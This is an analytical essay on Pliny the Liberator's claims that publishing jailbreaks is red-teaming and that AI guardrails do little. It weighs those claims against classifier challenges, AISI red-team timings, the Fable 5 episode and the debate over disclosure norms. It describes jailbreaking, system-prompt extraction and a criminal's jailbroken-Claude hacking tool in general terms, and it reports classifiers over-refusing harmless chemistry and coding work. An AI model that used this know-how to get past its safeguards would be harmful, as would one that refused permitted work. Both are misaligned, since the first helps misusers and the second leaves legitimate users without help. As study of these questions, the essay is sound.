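# Pliny the Liberator's case that public jailbreaking is red-teaming and AI guardrails are theater

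## Who Pliny is and what they argue

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an anonymous hacker who jailbreaks AI models, which means prompting them to produce output their developers meant to block. Since starting in 2023, Pliny has jailbroken one major chatbot after another, often within hours of its release, and has posted many of the working prompts online. Pliny calls this a public service. They also think that the safeguards do very little for real-world safety and that safety work should happen elsewhere. A person could accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

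### Guardrails, jailbreaks and red teams

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of books, websites and code. That collection includes a lot of chemistry and computer security, so the model learns something about making drugs and malware even if its developer doesn't want it to. Developers therefore add guardrails, a general term for measures that stop a model from giving certain output.

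Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects requests the model should refuse, has it respond to them, and has human raters or other AI models score the responses. Training then slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model so that it is more likely to refuse similar requests. The model keeps most of its knowledge of chemistry, so an unwanted answer becomes unlikely but is still possible.

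A classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's incoming requests or outgoing answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. It typically gives each text a score, and the developer sets the cutoff for blocking. A stricter cutoff stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as toxicology students. Developers also write a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything.

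A jailbreak gets past some or all of this using only input, without breaking into a server or touching the model's files. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses "jailbreaking" as another word for bypassing safeguards. Some jailbreaks get only a single forbidden answer out of a model, but Pliny specializes in universal jailbreaks, each of which is one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden output.

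Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. In computer security, a company normally hires the red team, and they agree in a contract which systems the team may attack and who sees the results. An outsider who finds a flaw is usually expected to follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed or fixed delay. Full disclosure means publishing the details at once, without waiting for a fix. Pliny does some contracted red-teaming, but posted the jailbreaks that made them famous straight to social media. Much of the dispute is over whether that still counts as red-teaming.

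### Pliny's work

The jailbreak of GPT-4o followed the usual pattern. OpenAI unveiled the model at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat (2024) reported that by 2:29 p.m. Pliny, then going by "Pliny the Prompter", had posted a prompt on X that bypassed its restrictions. Anyone who pasted the prompt into ChatGPT could get explicit song lyrics or have the model attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray.

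Other jailbreaks of Pliny's had produced more dangerous output, including instructions for making methamphetamine. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), a podcast interview from December, Pliny said a meth recipe remains a favourite test of whether a jailbreak has worked, because they can now recognise a correct one at a glance. Asked whether any AI had ever defeated them, Pliny answered "Not yet", and said it had been "day one every time".

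Almost nothing about Pliny's identity is public. They take their name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards an erupting Vesuvius, and they appear on podcasts only through a voice changer. On TWiT they said they were "not technical really before any of this" and became interested in early 2023, around the time GPT-4 was about to come out. The show's host, Leo Laporte, was not quite convinced, and remarked after Pliny left the call that they talked like someone from the hacking scene. The dates don't quite match either. VentureBeat says Pliny's online community was founded in May 2023, but in the same article, published a year after that date, Pliny says they started jailbreaking "about 9 months ago", which would be after the founding. They do it partly out of stubbornness, saying, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something."

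The community is BASI, a server on the chat platform Discord that began with a handful of Twitter friends setting each other challenges. Pliny told VentureBeat that the community's ultimate goal was to bring about "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which is presumably where the name comes from. Members trade jailbreaks and teach newcomers. In *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a joint interview with Pliny and their collaborator John V on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, John V put the membership at about 40,000. A few weeks later Laporte put it at more than 100,000, so the true size is uncertain.

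BT6 is smaller and more selective. The notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describe it as a "white-hat" collective, meaning hackers with good intentions, and say it has 28 members, vetted for skill and integrity. John V said BT6 examines everything attached to a model as well as the model itself, since an AI with access to a person's email and browser gives attackers many more ways in.

Pliny also keeps two public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub. Libertas holds jailbreak prompts, and Claritas holds system prompts that Pliny has extracted from commercial products.

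In 2024 Pliny was living on contract work that included red-teaming, and by late 2025 they were working part-time for various organisations, "sometimes the labs". They told Latent Space that getting rich was never the goal and that they would happily take donations or grants. On TWiT they called themselves a white hat who serves "the people first", but admitted that the developers might see them as a grey hat, someone whose methods are on the edge of what's acceptable. They also said they had made plenty of private disclosures, so they don't always publish at once.

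TIME (2025) put Pliny on its annual list of the most influential people in AI, in the "Thinkers" category. The magazine gave their occupation as "Digital jailbreaker" and reported that they had over 100,000 followers on X. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported Pliny's claim to have "liberated" Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the claim.

### The argument

Pliny has made the case in pieces, across the 2024 VentureBeat interview and the two podcasts of late 2025. The podcast transcripts are automatic and need to be read with some care. TWiT's has Pliny saying they went to "Latin school", a remark that is plainly the host's. On Latent Space, John V said some of the harshest lines against guardrails, including the one about "lackluster ineffective controls". Pliny's own argument has six premises.

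1. The space of possible prompts keeps growing, so attackers keep the advantage. New models accept longer inputs and more kinds of them, such as images and video. The defender has to cover all of that, while the attacker needs one gap. Pliny told Latent Space that the defenders are "fighting against infinity".

2. A seasoned attacker blocked by one model switches to another. On TWiT Pliny said where they would go: to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and alter, safeguards included. (Pliny says "open source".) The attacker can strip out the guardrails and then train the model further for the malicious job.

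3. Guardrails cost capability and creativity. Pliny's word for this is "lobotomization". They think that companies which care less about guardrails get better benchmark scores for the size of their models. They also tell of a chemistry professor, the head of a nonprofit that builds AI research agents, who had to give up on Claude because its classifier kept refusing harmless work. Pliny says they stepped in and jailbroke the information out of the model.

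4. Guardrails therefore serve publicity and enterprise clients more than safety. On Latent Space, Pliny granted that locking a model down on a weapons benchmark was good engineering, and said that it "helps with PR and enterprise clients".

5. Publishing jailbreaks shows the public what models can do and does the developers' testing for them. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that "in a way we're helping do their job for them". On TWiT they described their jailbreaks as free data for the companies.

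6. Safety work belongs in the physical world, or "meatspace". Pliny's example is the legal limits on buying pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of meth.

Pliny is famous for the first premise, but the argument depends mostly on the second. Jeff Jarvis, another of the TWiT hosts, asked whether effective guardrails were even possible. Pliny allowed that the developers might one day get a system "narrow enough that they have it the way they want it", but objected that by then malicious users would simply be on open-weight models. So the argument holds even if OpenAI and Anthropic build perfect guardrails, as long as a decent open-weight model is always close behind. Pliny said things would "maybe" be different if the labs were far ahead of open source. People can measure that gap, which makes this a better argument than "I always get in".

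The argument depends on the word "seasoned", though. Pliny spends hours a day talking to these systems and has a large community to trade tricks with. A person who can't jailbreak a chatbot may also struggle to find, run and retrain an open-weight model. How much the guardrails achieve depends on how many would-be attackers lack these skills, and on uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. None of the three interviews covers this.

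The interviews also contain signs that guardrails have some effect. In 2024 Pliny said the hardest targets were products that accept only limited input, such as voice, and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation. In an article reporting that OpenAI had patched their GPT-4o jailbreak, they claimed that nobody had ever fully patched one. Both can be true, since Pliny says a few retries or a couple of changed words usually make an old prompt work again. By December 2025 they conceded that models had become "a little harder to one shot" at companies that train on Pliny's published prompts. A jailbreak now takes some tweaking and perhaps several steps of conversation, which is a real obstacle for an attacker, though a small one for Pliny.

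The evidence for the third premise is thin. Pliny named no models and gave no figures in the remark about benchmark scores, and AI companies differ in many ways besides how much they care about guardrails. The chemistry professor's case is a single anecdote, although it's the kind of error a strict cutoff produces. The fourth premise is weak because a measure can be good publicity and also work, as bank vaults do.

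The fifth premise also conflicts somewhat with the first two. In 2024 Pliny defended red-teaming as the best chance of finding "harmful vulnerabilities and patching them before they get out of hand". But if guardrails are a waste of effort, helping a company patch them isn't much use to anybody. By late 2025 Pliny was calling the work "danger research", meant to map what models can do, "dark corners" included, as fast as possible so that people can reduce harm in the real world. On this view, guardrails are mainly an obstacle to researchers. Pliny complained on TWiT that even well-known independent researchers have trouble getting access to a model without its guardrails, so they need working jailbreaks to explore what it can do.

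This second version is more coherent, and Pliny and John V offer an example. On Latent Space, they said Pliny had posted a warning that one jailbroken model could direct a group of other AI agents in an attack, eleven months before Anthropic reported attackers using its coding tool that way. If the dates are right, Pliny anticipated this kind of attack. But John V complained that the companies had been "reactive instead of proactive", which suggests the warning didn't help defenders much. John V gave a better example of how publication can be useful when he described AI security startups that, by their account, scrape the BASI server for material to build their own guardrails, though this fits slightly awkwardly with the view that guardrails are pointless.

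### Freedom of information and sentient AI

Two of Pliny's motives have little to do with whether guardrails work.

One is freedom of information. Pliny told TWiT that information wants to be free and "probably should be in most cases", with "maybe a few exceptions". They didn't say what the exceptions were, an omission that matters because developers worry most about recipes for mass-casualty weapons. Their stronger argument is about power. By Pliny's count, more than a billion people now run their decisions through systems whose instructions they can't see, and the companies that write those instructions get to judge what is moral and safe. Pliny thinks users deserve an "ingredient list", and the purpose of Claritas is to provide one. That is separate from publishing jailbreaks, since a person could want every system prompt made public and still want the meth recipes blocked.

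The other motive concerns how humans treat AI. Pliny told VentureBeat that taking off the "chains" would reduce "the chances of a future adversarial situation between humans and sentient AI". The thought seems to be that a mind people have kept in restraints may come to see them as enemies. On Latent Space, Pliny put it more mystically, saying that humans and AI are heading for a symbiosis in which the freedom of one half will show up in the other. Pliny also told TWiT about an unnerving test in which a voice model began repeating that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. They told the story as an example of "AI psychosis", meaning the way long sessions with a chatbot can unsettle a person, and didn't present it as proof that the model was suffering.

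An unbeatable classifier would disprove the first premise, but Pliny would have just as much reason to resent the classifier on both of these grounds. Tests of guardrails can't settle either one. Conversely, a reader who finds the talk of sentient AI silly can still accept all six premises.

### Where the word "theater" comes from

Security theater means measures that look protective but do little to stop a determined attacker. Critics applied the idea to chatbot filters well before Pliny appeared on podcasts. The claim that guardrails are theater now circulates as Pliny's view, but the evidence that Pliny used the word "theater" is weaker than that suggests.

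On Latent Space, Pliny said that connecting guardrails to safety was "a waste of time". According to the transcript's labels, one of the hosts then brought up security theater and compared it to the TSA, the American airport security agency, patting down passengers. The start of Pliny's reply is missing from the transcript, which resumes mid-sentence with the word "theatrical". The next sentences are about jailbreak prompts, which Pliny likens to "a more efficient shovel" for digging into a model, so Pliny could have been calling either the guardrails or jailbreaking theatrical. The rest of the answer supports the host's point in substance, since Pliny says that locking down a benchmark has "very little to do with" real-world safety.

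Latent Space put this more strongly in its episode notes, which list among the topics why guardrails "are security theater that punishes capability while doing nothing for real safety". This changes "very little" to "nothing" and presents the host's comparison as the guests' position. Latent Space also writes that BT6 has no interest in any job where the data has to stay private. But in the transcript, John V says the group pushes for open data and, if the client refuses, takes the job anyway when that's the only way to get at the newest technology: "we're open source up until we can't be."

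Interviewers tend to go further than Pliny does. Laporte opened the TWiT interview by citing a colleague who had concluded from Pliny's work that there was no sense in even attempting AI safety. Pliny believes in AI safety but wants to pursue it by means other than guardrails.

In a TWiT interview recorded on 10 December 2025, after the Latent Space conversation, Pliny said that guardrails "start to feel like a really fruitless endeavor". They had told VentureBeat nearly the same thing a year and a half earlier, calling guardrails and filters "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny didn't use the word "theater" on TWiT. "Fruitless" is a milder charge because it means that the effort fails, whereas "theater" also implies that somebody is putting on a show. Pliny does suspect the companies of caring too much about PR, but on TWiT they described the people at the labs as brilliant and said that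 they "mean well".

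## Whether guardrails reduce harm

Pliny has repeatedly shown that a skilled person can break guardrails. But a guardrail that fails against Pliny every time can still reduce harm by stopping most of the people who would misuse a model, or by leaving those who get through with little they can use.

### The developers' case

Anthropic agrees with part of Pliny's case. In its June 2026 statement on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that someone will probably find universal ones in future. It therefore uses "defence in depth", which means several imperfect layers that an attacker has to beat together. The goal is for every jailbreak to be either narrow or very expensive to find. The layers are the model's refusal training, classifiers, and monitoring. Monitoring is meant to catch a successful attacker quickly and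 shut them out. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days for this purpose, and admits that the policy hurts it somewhat with customers.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many jailbreaks only unlock requests in a "safety margin", which the company thinks are probably harmless but deliberately sets its classifiers to block. The attacker gets an answer the system should have blocked, but not one that helps much with an attack. Anthropic later listed ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems among the things Fable 5's classifiers should always block. It listed finding a software flaw that other tools can also find as low-risk, though the classifiers still block a large fraction of such requests.

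This argument is sensible, but it is also convenient for a company that has to explain an embarrassing jailbreak. It needs checking against tests in which people tried to get the dangerous material.

### The 2025 challenge

Anthropic ran such a test in public in February 2025, on the system that Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) had described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the model should and shouldn't provide, and used a language model to generate many examples from it. They then trained two classifiers on those examples, one to check what the user types and one to check the answer as the model writes it.

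In an earlier private trial, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But that prototype also refused many harmless requests. The revised version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model did without classifiers. It let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the unprotected model, and required about 24% more computing power.

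The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that participants had to get the model to answer. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. By its count, 339 people took part, sending more than 300,000 messages over roughly 3,700 hours. The defences held for five days. Four people eventually passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

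So the classifiers were beaten, as Pliny's first premise predicts. But 335 people who came specifically to break the system didn't finish. Participants overall spent an average of about eleven hours each. Some of the 335 were surely only trying it casually, so their failure rate is weaker evidence about determined attackers than it seems.

On Latent Space, Pliny complained of a bug in the challenge's interface and a faulty judge, the automated system that marked the answers, and said they had refused to continue unless Anthropic opened the data. If the judge was unreliable, so is the count of four winners. The result also doesn't show how the classifiers would have held up against Pliny at full effort. Still, even by Anthropic's own numbers, somebody found a universal jailbreak within a week, so the classifiers slowed the jailbreak but didn't prevent it.

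### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were close in accuracy to those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. These findings strongly support Pliny's claim of "day one every time".

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that the newer one took much longer to jailbreak. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the older system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The newer system took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

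Later figures are in the same range. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead said some companies' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

Seven hours of work won't deter a government or a well-funded criminal gang, and it only has to be done once if the person who finds the jailbreak shares it. But it is a serious barrier for someone with no talent for jailbreaking, and the barrier seems to rise when companies spend money on it. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and attributed the differences in resistance mostly to effort and resources. This counts against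 Pliny's picture of a defender hopelessly "fighting against infinity", at least in biology, where companies have tried hardest. AISI found much less progress in other areas.

A count from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for flaws they find in AI systems, shows a similar trend. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) described running the company's catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Anthropic models. 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because Fable 5 went offline before the testing was over. Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say what each jailbreak unblocked, and 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing. The drop from 91 to 11 is not a precise measure of safety, but it is large.

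### Fable 5

Fable 5 went offline because of a jailbreak, and the episode shows how little the word can mean by itself.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. When Fable's classifiers flag a request in an area such as hacking or biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. SecurityWeek reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

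On 10 June Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said was the model's system prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, a well-known weakness of nearly all language models, but hadn't got past the separate classifiers. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign of anyone getting around the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

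The claim that some answers came from another model is plausible, because Opus 4.8 takes over on flagged requests. But Anthropic also used a narrow definition. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Two days later, it used "jailbreaking" for any bypass in its own statement. By the ordinary meaning, Pliny probably jailbroke Fable 5 by beating its refusal training, but the screenshots, as SecurityWeek described them, don't show that Pliny beat the classifiers. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) simply treated the restriction as bypassed.

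On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The controls followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) both trace the order to that report, while Hall blames Pliny's viral post for the shutdown. Pliny's post may have added to the alarm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports that officials were worried about Amazon's findings and a claim by another researcher, whom it doesn't name.

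Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that's right, the Amazon jailbreak gave an attacker essentially nothing new.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, so an outside opinion carries more weight. Before the order, the company had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the report showed a guardrail bypass. In her view, the model had repaired faulty code and helped test the repair, which defenders need every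 day. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence.

Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued from their own work with similar models that Fable's abilities weren't unique. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so they couldn't assess it.

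The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, so Moussouris was wrong that a fix was impossible. But Anthropic also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as she predicted. The company had made the model somewhat less useful to programmers in order to block a jailbreak that gave attackers little help. This is the best evidence so far for Pliny's complaint that guardrails make models less capable, and it arose because people treated every jailbreak as a disaster.

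### What an attacker gains

The Amazon case involved hacking, for which many other tools exist. Developers worry most about uplift in biology, where the evidence is mixed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. However, AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group who had only the internet. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

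These results can both be true, because writing good instructions is easier than carrying them out. The Hong result weakens the case for guardrails. Guardrails stop novices best, but if a chatbot barely helps novices, stopping them prevents very little harm. However, the models in that trial are now more than a year old, so the null result is weak evidence that current models barely help novices.

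### Whether attackers switch

Pliny's second premise is that a seasoned attacker who meets a good guardrail will move to an open-weight model. Moving is easy. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards hardly got in the way. The models were also cheaper to use. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

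An attacker who turns to open-weight models has to accept weaker ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The same month, Pliny forecast an open equivalent of Mythos by October. His forecast was consistent with that lag, since the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, dates from April, and adding 4 to 7 months gives August to November. However, AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation because Mythos Preview was an unusually big jump and open-weight developers might take longer to match it.

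A test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight, shows how much difference a few months' lead can make. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US government's AI testing centre, tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a separate set of 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. However, Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards didn't block the attempts.

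The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker using the public version has to get past those safeguards first, so the gap in the tests is roughly the extra ability that guardrails can keep from attackers. AISI calls the resulting delay an "adaptation buffer", time in which defenders can use the strongest models to fix things before everyone has similar ones. A buffer of 4 to 7 months is useful for patching software but a poor defence against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

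At least one criminal kept jailbreaking Claude instead of simply switching to other models. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* on research by the security company Cato Networks into a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. In March 2026 Trim posted a guide to bypassing the safeguards on Claude Opus, and recommended other models, including GLM-5 and Kimi, for when Claude refused. By June Trim was advertising an automated tool for finding and attacking weaknesses in websites. It used jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 for the most critical vulnerabilities and GLM-5 to write the reports on how to exploit them. Trim had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4.

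Trim's advertisement weakens both sides' arguments. If it is honest, the guardrails on Opus 4.8 didn't stop Trim. But Trim would have had no reason to use Claude if open-weight models were as good as Pliny's argument requires. Trim also said that the tool's instructions to Claude drew on a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Eleven days before the advertisement, Pliny had posted what they said was that prompt, though Trim may have got it elsewhere.

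### A worked example

How much harm guardrails prevent depends heavily on what blocked users can turn to instead. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. With guardrails, 900 give up at the first refusal, 80 use a public jailbreak, and 20 are experts who switch to an open-weight model. Each expert who succeeds does 100 units of harm, and anyone else who succeeds does 1.

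Without guardrails, the 980 ordinary misusers do 980 units of harm and the experts do 2,000, for a total of 2,980. With guardrails, 900 of the ordinary misusers give up and the total falls to 80 + 2,000 = 2,080. Guardrails therefore stop 90% of the people but reduce the harm by about 30%. If the open-weight model is worse and each expert can do only half as much harm with it, the total falls to 80 + 1,000 = 1,080, a cut of about 64%.

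The table repeats the sum for experts who are ten times more dangerous.

| Harm per expert | No guardrails | Guardrails, substitute equally good | Guardrails, substitute half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 2,980 | 2,080 (30% less) | 1,080 (64% less) |
| 1,000 units | 20,980 | 20,080 (4% less) | 10,080 (52% less) |

In the bottom row, stopping 900 amateurs prevents little harm, and nearly all of the benefit comes from making experts switch to a worse model. So Pliny is close to right about guardrails where a few experts do most of the damage and open-weight models are just as good. Where either condition fails, guardrails prevent a fair amount of harm. The benefit also shrinks when an expert jailbreaks the guarded model, as Trim did for part of the job, instead of switching.

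This calculation leaves out legitimate users. The open letter said Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that they became a joke among security workers on launch day, and Moussouris complained after the model's return that the restrictions amounted to "tying our goalie's hands". When a defender leaves a flaw unfixed because the model refused to help, the guardrails have caused harm. In Anthropic's early figures, at least 95% of sessions ran without any handover to the weaker model, which suggests that most people don't notice the guardrails. But security researchers and biologists could easily be interrupted far more often than that average suggests.

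On the other hand, without a clumsy guardrail, a company may not release a model at all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a finer one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In April 2026, Anthropic had given the first Mythos-class model, Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because it thought models of this class carried significant risks. It released Fable 5, which is in the same class, to the general public with much stronger safeguards. The company knew the extra false alarms would frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

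## Whether publishing jailbreaks quickly is a service

Guardrails stop amateurs partly because amateurs can't write their own jailbreaks. Anyone who posts a working prompt does the hard part for them. Pliny still considers the posting a public service, and an old, respectable argument from computer security supports that view.

### Full and coordinated disclosure

In a 2007 essay, Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea". He argued that secrecy only helps if attackers can't find a flaw on their own and the vendor will pay to fix a flaw that nobody knows about. He thought both assumptions were false. Flaws mostly hurt customers, so vendors see them as a PR problem, and a secret flaw causes no bad PR. By his account, researchers used to report flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced flaws without giving the details, and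 companies dismissed them as theoretical. Companies only started patching routinely once researchers published the full details.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that full disclosure leaves every user open to attack until a fix is ready, and that many of the attackers who use a published flaw would never have found it themselves. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of each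 report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls, without technical details.

These deadlines keep the threat that Schneier thought vendors needed. How well each approach works depends on how fast the vendor reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five criminals would find a flaw by themselves and 500 would use it if somebody published it. If the vendor fixes a privately reported flaw in 60 days, the five get 60 days each, or 300 attacker-days. If publication makes the vendor fix it within two days, the 500 get 1,000 attacker-days, so private reporting is better. But if the vendor takes a year to fix a privately reported flaw, the five get 1,825, and publication with a two-day fix is better. If the published flaw stays usable for a month, the 500 get 15,000, far worse than either private case.

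### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

The last of those cases is the worry with jailbreaks. A software bug is usually a specific mistake in the code, and it is gone once the vendor corrects it. A jailbreak often has no single mistake behind it, because the model has to generalise from the examples in its refusal training to every other request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that better training data can sharpen the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers, but that no model generalises perfectly, so attackers can always exploit some part of that boundary.

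Developers train against known attacks, and some use AI attackers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to find more. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the researcher Jasmine Cui objects that this amounts to giving the model a list of forbidden things, and no list is exhaustive. Schneier had made much the same point after other researchers automated the production of jailbreaks. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), he wrote that OpenAI could patch the published example, but that "there are infinitely more where that came from". This makes his 2007 essay hard to apply to jailbreaks, because its argument relied on publication leading to a fix.

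The researchers built the automated attacks using open-source models, but many of them also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Someone who posts a jailbreak for one company's model may therefore be posting one for several others, whose developers have had no warning. A fix can also make the product worse, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did.

Publishing a jailbreak also puts different people at risk than publishing a browser flaw does. Browser users can switch to another browser until a patch arrives, but a jailbreak mostly endangers strangers whom a misuser might attack, and they can't protect themselves by changing the software they use.

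Publishing a jailbreak is in some ways less dangerous than publishing a browser vulnerability. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a browser patch protects only the people who install it. The company can also search its logs for the published prompt and ban the accounts that used it. None of this applies to open-weight models, but a jailbreak adds little there because anyone can already remove the safeguards.

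In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more depends on things like whether attackers would have made it anyway, how easily each side can use it, and whether an adequate defence is possible. They conclude that publishing software flaws often favours defence, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work.

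Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, years before anyone jailbroke ChatGPT, but their factors fit jailbreaks well. An attacker can use a posted prompt by pasting it into a chat window, while a defender gets only one more example to add to the list. Posting therefore helps attackers more than defenders, unless attackers would have found the prompt anyway. It would give away very little if any competent person could jailbreak a new model on its first day. But Pliny's reputation suggests that jailbreaking takes rare talent, in which case posting the prompt lets everybody do what few could. That is closer to the truth for the best-defended systems, judging by how long AISI's experts needed to jailbreak them.

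Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) also start from the fact that jailbreaks carry over from one company's models to another's, but they see it as a reason for better reporting. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes standard report forms for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security bugs, and a shared system for sending one report to every developer it concerns. It also calls on companies to promise legal protection to researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Without that protection, researchers who report a jailbreak may be admitting that they broke the company's terms of use, so they have good reason to report anonymously or not at all.

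### If nobody can patch it, who benefits?

In 2024 Pliny defended red-teaming as a way to get flaws patched, but they also claimed that nobody had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks. If so, Pliny had never seen that benefit in full.

"Fully" matters here because published prompts help developers even when they lead only to partial patches. Pliny has conceded that companies training on the published prompts have become harder to beat. SecurityWeek reports that many ChatGPT jailbreaks no longer work, although researchers keep finding new ones.

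But a private email would give a developer the same training example without giving it to everyone else. The best argument for posting it publicly is that every developer can see it, including small ones that Pliny would never think to email. Longpre and colleagues want a shared system for this, and without one, a post on X is a crude substitute.

Pliny has a better reply, which is that publishing jailbreaks informs the public whether or not they get patched. Companies tell customers and governments that their models are safe, and Pliny shows, often within hours, that someone can get around the safeguards. This reply is even stronger if jailbreaks can't be fixed, since people have more need to know about a permanent weakness than a temporary one.

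However, the public can learn that a model is breakable without getting the prompt that breaks it. For example, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported in Fable 5's model card, a public technical document, that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

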